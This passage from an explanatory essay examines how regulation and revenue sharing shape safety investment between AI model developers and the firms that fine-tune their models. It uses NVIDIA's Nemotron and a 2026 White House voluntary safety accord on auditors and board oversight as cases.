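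If the firms split revenue evenly, any minimum safety level between 0.375 and 0.5 that applies only to the specialist would make the product less safe. A minimum of 0.38 would reduce safety by almost a quarter. In the paper's example, the firms renegotiate their shares after the regulator announces a minimum of 0.49. The developer gets about 88% of the revenue, and safety still falls to 0.49.

A strict rule for the specialist raises safety but takes away the specialist's entire profit. Rules for both firms produce the same level of safety and leave both better off than with no rules. Each firm is willing to do more if it can trust the other to do the same, and the rules provide that assurance.

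These results depend on strong assumptions: both firms know each other's costs, the regulator can measure safety and enforce the minimum perfectly, customers pay more for a safer product, and profits exclude harm to people who are not customers. The last two are doubtful for hospitals and banks, which may gain little from preventing harm to outsiders.

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, reaches a different conclusion using a newer economic model with several competing specialists. In this model, a minimum safety requirement for either the developer or the specialists does not reduce overall safety, because each specialist aims for a certain level of safety and makes up whatever the developer leaves undone. Suppose a travel agency wants the benefit of 1,000 safety examples for its chatbot, and the developer's training is equivalent to 300. The agency adds the other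 700. If a regulator requires 900, the agency still reaches 1,000, so the developer gains no new opportunity to cut back.

Which analysis is more realistic depends on how specialists respond to a less safe model. A bank with its own testing team may notice the difference and correct it, as Tsoy assumes, while a small hospital may do the same amount of safety work regardless, which is closer to the earlier analysis. Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks. He finds that very strict rules could drive the developer out of the market. Even without rules, the developer may invest too little in safety because it receives only part of the benefit.

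The EU avoids the worst case in the earlier model because its rules cover both original developers and the companies that adapt their models. But most developers of general-purpose models mainly have to provide documentation, and only those with the most powerful models must assess and reduce serious risks. A developer could meet the ordinary duties and still leave much of the safety work to the hospital.

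### A toolmaker that earns its money from chips

NVIDIA doesn't fit any of these models well. When a hospital downloads Nemotron, NVIDIA receives no share of the hospital's revenue. That makes δ zero in the equations, where a developer with no share of the revenue invests nothing. NVIDIA builds Nemotron anyway because it expects to sell more GPUs.

*The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2026) may offer the closest published economic model. In it, a provider charges two competing firms for the computing power they use to fine-tune its AI model, and again when they run the result. Qian, Mehra and Liu find that policies that make the firms compete harder on quality always benefit consumers. They also raise the provider's profit and reduce the firms' profits. If buyers could judge safety as easily as other kinds of quality, a company that sells computing power might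 therefore gain from stricter comparisons between its customers' products.

The safety game can also be adapted to a chip seller. Suppose the hospital keeps all the revenue, a regulator requires it to reach a safety level of 0.8, and the chip seller earns half of whatever the hospital spends on training. If the hospital starts with a free model at a safety level of zero, it spends 0.8² = 0.64, and the chip seller earns 0.32. If the free model starts at 0.25, the hospital spends 0.55² ≈ 0.30, and the chip seller earns 0.15. The chip seller would therefore pay to make the model safer and sell less computing power as a result.

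This effect is probably tiny. Scale AI spent only about $186 on computing when it trained a Nemotron model against profiling, while a busy chatbot may need GPUs for years. NVIDIA would therefore gain much more from persuading the hospital to adopt a model than from making its safety training expensive.

A chip seller has a reason to do some safety work. If the regulator required a safety level of 1.1, a hospital starting from zero would have to spend 1.21 to earn 1.1, so it would buy no chips. The seller would then want to contribute enough to make the project worthwhile for the hospital, but would have no financial reason to do more. Free tests and safety recipes suit this incentive well because they reduce the hospital's costs while leaving the hospital to do the work and answer for the result.

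*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) describes how a developer can lower the cost of adapting its model by sharing more information, tools and rights, which encourages other companies to invest in the model and use it more. NVIDIA's move to a simpler licence would have a similar effect by removing a legal risk that might have put customers off.

### What NVIDIA promised the White House

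NVIDIA has also accepted some responsibility for its own systems. On 29 September 2026, it and five other companies signed an agreement with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

The companies agreed to work with independent auditors, who will assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). They also promised to try to keep their AI tools from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways. The companies have until 31 December to hire the auditors. They also set dates in January for control standards and board reviews, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026).

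The other signatories are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX. Microsoft is not among them.

An audit could find weak safeguards in a Nemotron model before thousands of companies build on it, which would help even customers who never run a safety test. But once the Munich hospital has retrained the model, the hospital's intentions matter as well as NVIDIA's, and auditors can learn little about the new version from testing the original. NVIDIA's auditors could ask the company to fine-tune its models in the ways customers are likely to, then check how many requests the models still refuse. The reported commitments do not require this, or require the hospital to hire its own auditor.
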